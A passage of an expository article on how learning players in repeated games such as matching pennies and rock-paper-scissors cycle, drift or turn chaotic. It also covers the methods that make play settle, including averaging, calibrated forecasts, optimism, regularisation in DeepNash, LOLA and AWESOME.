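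From the third stretch on, each stretch lasts two rounds longer than the one before, because a losing player doesn't react until the opponent's old surplus of heads or tails has disappeared from the count, and that surplus is a little larger each time. But the surplus grows more slowly than the number of rounds played. After 993 rounds, the player with the more lopsided record has shown one side 53.2 per cent of the time, and after 9,901 rounds the figure is 51.0 per cent.

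In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that if both sides use fictitious play in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the frequencies of their moves approach equilibrium. The play itself doesn't settle. By round 9,901 each player is showing the same side about 400 times in a row before switching. Fictitious play is also as exploitable as the one-throw predictor. An outsider who plays the mismatcher's part and knows the matcher's rule can win every round by showing whichever side he has shown less often so far.

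### Games in which the average keeps moving

Robinson's theorem depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a game in which even the frequencies never settle. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 point and a loss or a tie scores 0. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each throw a third of the time, which earns each of them an average of a third of a point per round.

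Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors and break ties by the same rule. If the first opens with rock and the second with paper, they keep that pair of throws for 1 round, then move to new pairs for 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. In the long run, each stretch is almost 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the latest stretch always makes up about a third of the record and can always move the average. The first player throws scissors in 63 per cent of the first 184 rounds but only 27 per cent of the first 427. In matching pennies, each stretch is only two rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a smaller share of the record. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) reports the same kind of pattern in simulations of fictitious play, with one move periodically taking over from the others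 and the period growing exponentially.

Both players win more often than they would at equilibrium. They never tie, so one of them scores in every round. After 427 rounds, the first player has won 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent each would expect at equilibrium.

Vidal gives a contrasting example. Two players each choose A or B, and both get the worst payoff if they choose the same. They start with a slight expectation that the other will play B, as though they had already seen B 1.5 times and A once, so both play A. The counts are now 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so both play B. They keep switching together forever. Each plays A half the time, which matches an equilibrium of the game, but they get the worst payoff in every round. Two people tossing coins would avoid it half the time.

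### The gradient version

Players using fictitious play jump from one move to another. Many learning systems instead use gradient ascent, adjusting their probabilities a little at a time in whatever direction raises their payoff. For matching pennies, the arithmetic is short enough to do in full.

Let *p* be the matcher's chance of showing heads and *q* the mismatcher's, and write *x* = 2*p* − 1 and *y* = 2*q* − 1. Both numbers run from −1 (always tails) to +1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the matcher's average payoff is

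2[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = *xy*

The mismatcher's is −*xy*. The matcher's payoff rises with *x* at the rate *y*, and the mismatcher's rises with *y* at the rate −*x*. If both players take a step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

*x*′ = *x* + η*y*
*y*′ = *y* − η*x*

The squared distance from equilibrium becomes

*x*′² + *y*′² = (*x* + η*y*)² + (*y* − η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²)

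because the terms 2η*xy* and −2η*xy* cancel. So the distance grows every round, whatever the step size. At η = 0.1 it doubles in about 139 rounds, while the players circle the equilibrium once every 63. If the matcher starts at 55 per cent heads and the mismatcher at 50 per cent, the distance starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 after about 463 rounds. By then the circle is wide enough to take each player almost to the point of always showing the same side.

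Meanwhile, the average of *x* hardly moves. Each round changes *y* by −η*x*, so the sum of all the *x* values is the total fall in *y* divided by η. Over those 463 rounds, *y* starts at 0 and ends between about −1 and 1, so the average of *x* is within about 1/(0.1 × 463), or 0.02, of zero. The matcher's average chance of heads is therefore within about one percentage point of a half, even though its chance in individual rounds has swung from almost 0 to almost 1.

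Each step would raise the player's payoff if the other stood still, so neither player is making a mistake about its given objective. They drift outwards because their steps have length. The two adjustments together point along the tangent to the circle, and a straight step along a tangent always ends outside the circle. Shorter steps reduce the drift. A full turn takes the players about 37 per cent further out at η = 0.1, and about 3 per cent further out at η = 0.01. If the steps were infinitely short, the players would go round the same circle forever.

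### Endless return and outward drift

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that something very like the circle appears for a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". At each moment a player adds up what every move would have earned so far, then chooses the mix of moves that maximises this total minus a penalty for concentrating on few moves. Without the penalty, the rule would be fictitious play. One choice of penalty gives a version of gradient ascent. Another, based on entropy, gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each move's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

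The theorem covers zero-sum games played in continuous time that have an equilibrium in which every move gets some probability, as in matching pennies. In these games, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. The proof combines two facts. In the space of accumulated payoff differences, a set of starting points can change shape as play proceeds but never loses volume, so the paths can't all converge to one point. A second quantity stays constant along each path, as the distance from the centre does in the circle, and this keeps the paths within a bounded region.

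In zero-sum games where every equilibrium leaves some moves unused, the players gradually drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play can settle only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and each player always makes the same move in it, so neither has a reason to be unpredictable.

All these players have low average regret. After time *t*, it is at most a constant divided by *t*, whatever the opponent does. With the entropy penalty and two moves, the constant is the natural logarithm of 2, so the average regret after 100 units of time is below 0.007 per unit. Low regret is therefore no evidence that play has settled. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also note that regret analysis can't be used to distinguish a system that converges from one that cycles.

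Actual programs update in steps, which can drive play away from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed this in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* for games with an equilibrium that uses every move. They measured the gap between the equilibrium and the players' current strategies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and found that an update never reduces it. The strategies end up near the boundary, where a player almost never uses some of its moves. As in the gradient example, this happens because the continuous paths curve while the steps are straight.

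*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. The theorem does not cover classical rock-paper-scissors, which fails one of its assumptions. Players don't need to see each other's exact probabilities for this drift to occur. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players learn only from moves drawn at random from those probabilities, and a strategy can still go to the boundary with probability 1 while the averages come close to equilibrium.

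### Chaos

A path that keeps returning near its starting point may be regular enough to forecast, like the path of a planet, or it may be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by adjusting the frequencies of their throws to raise their average scores. In the zero-sum version they found Hamiltonian chaos, the kind that occurs in mechanical systems without friction. Some starting points lead to simple paths and others to irregular ones. Two irregular paths that start almost identically diverge until they have nothing in common. Sato and colleagues report that the chaos is transient when the game is not zero-sum.

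The system has no friction when players remember past results perfectly. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* finds that when players gradually forget old results, the system generally loses something like energy as it runs, and can fall into a regular cycle or a different sort of chaos. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even in games with only two moves per player. It also argues that when several forecasting strategies meet, the resulting complexity can prevent even rational, perfectly informed players from doing better than cruder ones.

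In the zero-sum case, players still earn the value of the game on average in the long run, even when their play is chaotic. A 2025 paper, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, describes a more worrying case, in which agents with closely aligned interests share common resources and learn with fixed step sizes. Their play becomes chaotic without returning to where it began, their regret can be large, and their average results are worse than at equilibrium. An example would be commuters who keep crowding the same road because each is reacting to yesterday's traffic. So conflict makes cycling more likely, but agents with similar interests can also fail to settle because they overreact to one another.

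### Players with memory

In the models so far, a player's probabilities change as it learns, but within a round they don't depend on what has just happened. The Bell Labs machines, by contrast, played one way after a win and another after a loss. *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) gives learning players this ability.

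A player with two moves and a memory of one round can face four situations, and it learns a separate probability for each. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in games like matching pennies, the only equilibrium is to ignore the memory and use the same mix of moves in all four situations. The players don't reach this equilibrium, and very close to it, each of the four probabilities follows its own nearly circular orbit. Further out, the probabilities begin to affect each other, and the players drift away from equilibrium even when their learning steps are tiny, which players without memory don't do.

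Two simulations began with all the probabilities at 0.8, except for one probability in the second run, which began at 0.801. The runs stayed close together until about time 320 but had diverged by about 420. In simulations with longer memories and more moves, the players also drifted outwards and spent increasingly long stretches playing almost only one move. Fujimoto and colleagues note that cycles of this kind generally don't converge even on average, so memory may remove the one form of stability that Robinson's theorem establishes. Their evidence for the drift comes from approximations near the equilibrium and from simulations. They proved only that the equilibrium is unique and that two learning rules are equivalent.

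### Networks that model each other

One might expect players who model their opponent to do better than players who adjust their own habits. *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, by Taiji and Ikegami, tested this in the late 1990s on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one round to the next.

One kind of player, "Bob", trains a network to predict the opponent's next move from Bob's own moves, giving less weight to older rounds. He then tries every possible sequence of his next ten moves on the network and chooses the one with the best predicted score. The other kind, "Alice", assumes she faces a Bob. She trains a network to represent Bob's model of her, and looks four moves ahead.

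Bob learnt to predict a fixed opponent playing tit for tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move, and cooperated with it for more than 100 games. When two Bobs played each other, each initially predicting that the other would play tit for tat, cooperation soon broke down. Over a long, irregular phase, each network repeatedly revised its model of the other. After 210 games, both predicted that the other would always defect, and from then on both always defected. Smaller networks reached this point sooner, after 90 games in one case, because they could hold only simple models of the opponent.

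Two Alices playing each other did no better. Each reasoned that an occasional defection wouldn't spoil the other's good opinion of her, and both were wrong for the same reason. Against Bob, Alice got away with occasional defections for about 50 games, while her model of his network resembled the real one. But many different networks fit the same short record, and she eventually settled on a wrong one.

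Taiji and Ikegami attribute the problem to limits on what each player can represent. Bob changes his strategy after every game, so a network that represents a fixed strategy cannot represent him. Alice can represent a Bob, because her model includes how he learns, but she cannot represent another Alice. So when two players of the same kind met, each modelled the other as simpler than it was, and the models fitted only once both players always defected. Neither player's model had the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's result requires.

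Mutual defection was not inevitable, though. With simpler predictors that stopped learning once their model was nearly perfect, several cooperative outcomes became stable, some of them because the players misunderstood each other. A companion paper, *Dynamics of Learning Agents in Dilemma Games* (Taiji and Ikegami, 1999), found that some versions of the payoffs could sustain cooperation if each player believed the other was playing tit for tat. These results all come from a few runs of very small networks, but they show that mutual modelling can end, and that it may end in an outcome the players don't want.

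### Games in which outguessing comes to an end

In some games, every round of outguessing brings the players closer to a resting point. In the best-known example, each person in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66⅔, so no one has a reason to pick anything higher. But if nobody does, two-thirds of the average can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on down to zero. Vidal calls this reasoning iterated dominance. Players rule out every move that is worse than another whatever the others do, then do the same with the moves that remain.

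Players who only react to past play also approach zero. Suppose each expects the last average to repeat and picks two-thirds of it. If the first average is 50, the next three are 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, and ten rounds after the first the average is below 1. If players instead use fictitious play, responding to the average over all past rounds, their picks keep falling but much more slowly, and are still about 3.7 after 1,000 rounds.

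The outcome changes if the numbers form a circle. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play the Mod Game, which rewards a player for being exactly one step ahead of others and in which the lowest number follows the highest. The groups' choices went round in stable cycles. Participants reasoned about two steps ahead and gained about another half-step with each session, so thinking harder didn't stop the cycles. People try to stay ahead of the crowd in both games, but only the two-thirds game has a bottom for them to reach.

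Potential games have a bottom too, though one that is harder to see. A game belongs to this class if a single function *P* of everyone's moves keeps track of all the players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes moves,

change in that player's payoff = change in *P*

Any player who gains by switching therefore raises *P*. There are finitely many combinations of moves, so *P* can't rise forever. If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain, they must eventually stop, and the combination they stop at is an equilibrium in definite moves.

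Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes for every car on it. If all three take the first road, each trip takes 30 minutes. If one driver switches to the second road, that driver's trip takes 10 minutes and the other two take 20 minutes each. Neither of those two would save time by switching as well, because the trip would still take 20 minutes, so nobody moves again. Here *P* is the negative of a sum that counts 10 for the first car on each road, 20 for the second and 30 for the third. The switch raises *P* from −60 to −40, and this increase of 20 equals the number of minutes the driver saved.

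Taking turns matters because if all three drivers react to yesterday's jam at the same moment, they all move to the empty road and meet there, much as Vidal's two players kept choosing the same letter. Gradual adjustment reduces the problem. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work, which found that under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, play converges in potential games, cycles in zero-sum games and is chaotic in several other classes.

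Similarly, Vidal notes that once players using fictitious play reach a strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing moves, they stay there. Each repetition makes them more confident that the others will repeat their moves too. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium.

### How often do games cycle?

Pangallo and colleagues asked which kind of game is typical. They generated payoff tables at random, varying the number of moves available to each player and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. A correlation of −1 means a zero-sum game, 0 means unrelated interests and +1 means identical interests. They then looked for cycles that arise when players take turns making the best response to each other's last move.

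In the smallest case, each player has two moves and one best response to each of the opponent's two moves, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns for the pair. Two of them are cycles like the one in matching pennies, one running clockwise and the other anticlockwise. So if the payoffs are unrelated, one random game in eight has a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84 per cent of games have at least one cycle, and 36 per cent have no resting point. Cycles are much more common when the players' payoffs conflict. Even with only 10 moves each, a correlation of −0.7 leaves 2.7 per cent of games free of cycles.

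A cycle of best responses doesn't prove that a more sophisticated learner will cycle. Pangallo and colleagues tested whether such cycles predict a failure to settle by running six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves each, from 100 starting points per game. The rules included fictitious play and one in which each player predicts the opponent's next adjustment and responds to it in advance. For every rule, the share of cycles in a game's best responses explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often learning failed to settle. Predicting the opponent's next adjustment didn't stop players from cycling. Fictitious play settled more often than the cycles suggested, because it can approach a mixed equilibrium.

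Learning seems less likely to settle when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied random games with many moves and found that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. Every player in their games affects every other, but Hussain and colleagues show that large numbers of players can settle if each interacts with only a few neighbours and experiments enough.

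Real auctions and markets are not randomly generated, as Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge. They compare their method with the ecologist Robert May's work in the 1970s, which showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must be atypical, and ecologists are still working out how. Games that people design may be atypical too. A designer who wants systems that outguess each other to settle would have to deliberately build a game with a resting point the players can reach, since complicated, competitive games rarely have one by chance.

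## What makes the cycling stop?

A designer who can't change the game can still change how the players learn. Matching pennies has an equilibrium, where both players toss fair coins, but players who use fictitious play or gradient ascent circle it or drift away from it. Some changes to the learning rule make only the average of play converge while the play itself keeps cycling, and others make the play itself converge.

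### Playing the average

The simplest remedy is to play the average of the cycle. The two copies that played rock-paper-scissors were easy to exploit, but each threw rock, paper and scissors equally often. A new player who picked each throw at random from copy A's record would play the equilibrium strategy, and an opponent who knew this still couldn't exploit it.

The same trick works in any two-player zero-sum game if both players have low regret. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Let *ū* be the first player's average payoff, and let *p̄* and *q̄* be the averages of the two players' strategies. The second player's low regret means that no reply to *p̄* would have reduced the first player's average payoff below *ū* − ε. The first player's low regret means that no strategy would have earned her more than *ū* + ε against *q̄*. Some strategy earns at least the value of the game,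 *v*, against *q̄*, so *ū* is at least *v* − ε. Therefore *p̄* guarantees at least *v* − 2ε, and its exploitability is at most 2ε.

Poker programs rely on this result. Poker has far too many complete strategies for a program to store a regret for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead stores a regret for each action at each decision point. A decision point consists of the player's own cards and the betting so far. The method weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would allow the game to reach that point. The program then picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 30, raising has 10 and folding has a negative regret, it calls 75 per cent of the time and raises 25 per cent. Low regret at every decision point ensures low regret over the whole game,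 so the average strategies approach equilibrium.

With the original method, the strategies may keep cycling throughout training. The cycling ends because the programmers save the average strategy and use that to play. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of the method to solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand on average against their solution. In their runs the latest strategies also came close to equilibrium, so they used those instead of the average, although they had no proof that the latest strategies would get close.

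Players can also use the average while they are still learning. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), Yang Cai, Haipeng Luo and colleagues have each player run a learning rule in private and play the running average of the strategies it produces. To update the rule, a player needs to know how each move would have done against the opponent's latest private strategy, which the opponent never plays. The player can work this out from successive averages. If the opponent's average is 50 per cent heads after 10 rounds and 51 per cent after 11, the private strategy in round 11 was 11 × 51 − 10 × 50 = 61 per cent heads. The same arithmetic works on payoffs.

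This makes the play itself settle, where before only its average did. In zero-sum games, with a suitable private rule, what the players could still gain by deviating after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. That was one of the strongest results of 2025 on settled play, but it assumes that both players adopt the scheme and learn exactly what every move would have earned.

### Calibrated forecasts

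Averaging can fail outside zero-sum games. In Shapley's game, a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even the averages of how often each move is played never settle under fictitious play. In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) showed that calibrated forecasts solve this problem, though the players then approach correlated equilibrium rather than Nash equilibrium.

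In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire draws a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own move. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light does something similar when it shows one driver green and the other red. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which the umpire draws each player's move independently.

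In Shapley's game, the umpire can choose with equal probability among the six pairs of throws that don't tie. A player told to throw rock knows that the opponent has been told to throw paper or scissors, with equal probability. Rock and scissors would each win half the time and paper would never win, so the player has no reason to disobey. Each player earns an average of ½, compared with ⅓ in the Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play visits the same six pairs, but Foster and Vohra point out that the frequencies of those pairs never come close to equal.

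A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Over all the days on which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent. Suppose that in the first *t* rounds a player has made the forecast *p* on *N*(*p*, *t*) occasions, and that the opponent played move *j* in a fraction ρ(*p*, *j*, *t*) of them. The player is calibrated if, for every move *j*,

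the sum over all forecasts *p* of |ρ(*p*, *j*, *t*) − *p*ⱼ| × *N*(*p*, *t*)/*t* → 0

Copy A fails this test because it was always certain of its forecasts, but they were right only half the time. After paper, copy B threw paper and rock equally often. A player who forecast this even split would have thrown paper, but copy A threw scissors.

Foster and Vohra proved that if both players make calibrated forecasts and play best responses to them, the frequencies of their pairs of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, such a player throws rock only when it is a best response to her forecast. Because she is calibrated, the opponent's throws in the rounds where she threw rock match the average of her forecasts for those rounds. Rock was best against each of those forecasts, so it is also best against their average, and she couldn't have gained by replacing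 all those rocks with another throw. The same holds for every throw and for the other player, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires.

No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent, because an opponent who knows the forecasting rule can contradict each forecast. Foster and Vohra avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, and they prove that a forecaster can then become calibrated whatever the opponent does. The opponent can still make individual forecasts wrong, but not consistently in one direction.

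Their theorem also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. Suppose both players in matching pennies forecast a 50% chance that the other will show heads in every round, which makes heads and tails equally good choices. If both break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the matcher wins every time.

Calibrated players can keep changing their moves, and even the frequencies of those moves only have to approach the set of correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra show that, for almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any member of that set, depending on how they forecast. Players can also approach the set without elaborate forecasts. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, gives a rule in which players switch moves with probabilities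 that depend on their regret.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner adjusts to where it expects the opponent to be next. In the gradient version of matching pennies, *x* and *y* measure how far the matcher and the mismatcher lean towards heads, and the equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. Each player guesses that the opponent's next change will equal its last one. Writing *x*₋₁ and *y*₋₁ for the values one round earlier, the matcher expects the mismatcher to move to *y* + (*y* − *y*₋₁), so the updates become

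next *x* = *x* + 2η*y* − η*y*₋₁
next *y* = *y* − 2η*x* + η*x*₋₁

With plain gradient steps at η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium doubled in about 139 rounds, but now it halves in about 137. The mismatcher's *y* changes by roughly −η*x* each round, so the matcher's update is close to *x* + η*y* − η²*x*. The last term pulls both players in by about η², or 1 per cent, per round. Plain steps push them out by about half that, so overall they move inwards by about 0.5 per cent per round.

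The optimistic learners still circle the equilibrium about once every 62 rounds, but the circle shrinks, so their actual play settles as well as its average. In the 463 rounds that took the plain learners from a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium to a distance of 1, the optimistic learners go from 0.1 to about 0.01, which puts the matcher's chance of heads within half a percentage point of 50%.

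Both players have to make the correction. If only the matcher does, the pull is half as strong and just cancels the outward push, so the players circle at almost the same distance for hundreds of rounds. The step size η also has to stay below about 0.58, or the optimistic players spiral outwards too.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list optimistic methods among those that provably converge in zero-sum games. Another is the extragradient method, in which players take a trial step, find which way they would move from there, and then move in that direction from where they started. These guarantees don't hold in every kind of game. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* shows that the optimistic form of multiplicative weights becomes chaotic in coordination games, where the players' interests coincide.

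Convergence can also take a very long time. In 2024, Cai and colleagues showed that, however many rounds one chooses, there is a zero-sum game with two moves per player in which optimistic multiplicative weights stays far from equilibrium for at least that long. The rule bases its choices on all past results, so a move's old advantage can outweigh recent results for a long time.

### A pull towards a reference strategy

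Regularisation gives each player a reason to stay near a reference strategy. In matching pennies, let the reference be *a* for the matcher and *b* for the mismatcher, and let τ be the strength of the pull:

next *x* = *x* + η[*y* − τ(*x* − *a*)]
next *y* = *y* + η[−*x* − τ(*y* − *b*)]

Suppose that in the reference, the matcher shows heads 55 per cent of the time and the mismatcher 50 per cent, so *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. With τ = 0.5, both changes are zero at *x* = 0.02 and *y* = −0.04, where the matcher shows heads 51 per cent of the time and the mismatcher 48 per cent. At η = 0.1, the players halve their distance from this point in about 15 rounds. Their play settles there instead of at the equilibrium because the pull towards the reference has changed the game slightly.

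The remedy is to make the resting point the new reference and start again. Each stage cuts the distance from the true equilibrium by about 55 per cent. After four stages of 100 rounds, the distance has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.004. A weaker pull would bring the players closer to equilibrium in each stage, but they would take longer to settle.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a system from the AI company DeepMind that uses this method to play Stratego. Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, then tries to capture the opponent's flag. DeepNash starts from a random reference policy and changes the rewards to discourage departures from it. A neural network then learns to play the modified game using an approximation of the replicator dynamics until its policy settles, and that policy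 becomes the next reference. DeepNash doesn't search ahead or build an explicit model of its opponent.

On the online platform Gravon, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert human players and reached the all-time top three. It also won at least 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs. Its developers report that training converges in practice to an approximate Nash equilibrium. However, Stratego is too large for anyone to compute the best counter to DeepNash, so we don't know how exploitable DeepNash is. Strong players didn't find a reliable way to beat it in these matches, but that is weaker evidence than the figure for poker.

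Smoothing is a simpler kind of regularisation. A smoothed player chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(*q*/τ), where *q* is the payoff the player expects from it. If the mismatcher has shown heads 51 per cent of the time, a matcher using fictitious play shows heads every time, while a smoothed matcher with τ = 0.1 does so about 60 per cent of the time. A small change in the record therefore changes play only modestly, and play settles once the record does.

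Rivals have little reason to use the same learning rule. Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proved that two players in a zero-sum game reach equilibrium, or come near it if they experiment, under any pairing of three rules: fictitious play, its smoothed form, and a method that learns only from the player's own payoffs. This holds even when one player sees the other's moves only some of the time. With plain fictitious play, however, the players' moves keep switching even after their estimates settle.

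### Anticipating the opponent's learning

An optimistic learner predicts the opponent's next adjustment and takes it as given. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, went further with a method known as LOLA, in which a learner tries to influence that adjustment. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, with step size δ. LOLA adds a second term:

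change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and ∇₂ means the rate of change as θ₂ varies. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the opponent's strategy affect the learner's payoff. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the learner's strategy affects the direction of the opponent's next step, and η is the assumed size of that step.

In one round of matching pennies, for example, V₁ = *xy* and V₂ = −*xy*, so the first factor is *x*, the second is −1, and the added term is −δη*x*. A matcher who favours heads knows that the mismatcher will respond by favouring tails, so LOLA moves her back towards playing heads and tails with equal probability. The added term has nearly the same form as the optimistic correction, as the table shows for η = δ = 0.1.

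| Rule | Matcher's next *x* | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | *x* + η*y* | doubles in 139 rounds |
| Optimism | about *x* + η*y* − η²*x* | halves in 137 rounds |
| Reference strategy, τ = 0.5 | *x* + η*y* − ητ(*x* − *a*) | falls by 55 per cent per stage |
| LOLA | *x* + η*y* − η²*x* | halves in 139 rounds |

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on players who remember the previous round, like those that Fujimoto and colleagues found drifting away from equilibrium. Across 50 training runs of repeated matching pennies, LOLA players ended at the equilibrium 98.8 per cent of the time and ordinary gradient learners never did. When the players had to estimate gradients from sample games, LOLA players ended there 93.2 per cent of the time and ordinary learners 13.2 per cent.

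In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player scored −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Ordinary learners nearly always defected and averaged −1.98. LOLA players learnt tit for tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06. Each LOLA player still maximised only its own payoff, but took into account that defecting would teach the other to defect.

A LOLA player also outscored an ordinary learner when they met, −1.28 to −1.54. A player that anticipated LOLA itself scored −1.17 against a LOLA player, which was worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA players each scored against one another. In a tournament with other learning methods, LOLA came first in the prisoner's dilemma but only near the middle in matching pennies.

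These results depend on knowing a lot about the opponent, because the basic method needs the opponent's payoffs and the exact parameters of its strategy. In a game where two players collect coloured coins and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA players with this information picked their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to infer each other's strategies from observed moves, the figure fell to about 60 per cent. Foerster and colleagues also left open whether an opponent that searched more widely than gradient methods do could exploit LOLA.

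LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. Later methods address this and other weaknesses. In 2019 Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed that LOLA can miss stable resting points, and combined it with a more cautious rule that converges to them. In 2022 Timon Willi and colleagues trained players whose assumptions about each other's learning were consistent, and Chris Lu and colleagues replaced LOLA's one-step look-ahead with trial and error over the opponent's whole course of learning. In 2026 Marissa Weis and colleagues trained sequence models against a varied set of partners. The sequence models learnt to cooperate, and to adapt within a single episode, without a built-in model of how their partners learn.

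### Keeping an equilibrium in reserve

A program can also work out an equilibrium in advance and fall back on it when outguessing fails. The program in Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* adapts when its opponents seem to be playing fixed strategies and otherwise returns to equilibrium. It starts by assuming that everyone is playing the equilibrium it has computed. After each block of rounds, it checks how often each player made each move against the equilibrium probabilities. If the difference is too large, it drops that assumption, tries a move at random and looks for the best response to what the others seem to be doing. If their play changes too much from one block to the next, it discards everything it has learned and starts again.

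A fair coin gives more than 60 or fewer than 40 heads in about 4 per cent of blocks of 100 tosses, so with that test two equilibrium players would eventually get a false alarm and restart. The program therefore uses longer blocks and stricter tests as it goes on. In 10,000 tosses, a deviation of five percentage points is ten standard deviations from the expected value.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the program learns a best response to any opponents who eventually play fixed strategies, and that copies of it settle at a Nash equilibrium. The strategies themselves converge, not just their averages, and the result holds for any finite number of players and moves. But the program needs a description of the game and a way to compute an equilibrium, and all its copies must compute the same one. The guarantees also don't cover opponents who keep adapting by some other rule.

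### Limits on any learning rule

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) shows why a general remedy is so hard to find. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on the players' strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Fictitious play and gradient ascent are uncoupled, unlike LOLA. The paper proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule that depends only on the current strategies can guarantee that play reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one.

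One of their examples has three players in a circle, each trying to show a different side of a coin from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. If one of player 3's winning payoffs rises from 1 to 1.1, the new equilibrium has player 1 showing heads 1.1/2.1 = 52.4 per cent of the time, while the others still toss fair coins. An uncoupled rule that reaches this equilibrium must leave player 1 at 52.4 per cent when the others are at 50. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so the rule must also leave her there in the original game.

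The same argument works for any nearby percentage and for each player, so no player tends to return to 50 per cent while the other two are at 50 per cent. Play can settle only if small disturbances shrink in every direction. In this game the rates at which they grow and shrink add up to zero, so if disturbances shrink in one direction, they must grow in another.

This theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a conservation law under which coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it.

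Chance and memory can also stop the cycling. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that if players experiment at random and remember the last two rounds, an uncoupled rule can reach an equilibrium in definite moves whenever the game has one. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, prove that from any starting point in any finite game, such searches have a path to a Nash equilibrium along which players who are already making a best response never change strategy.

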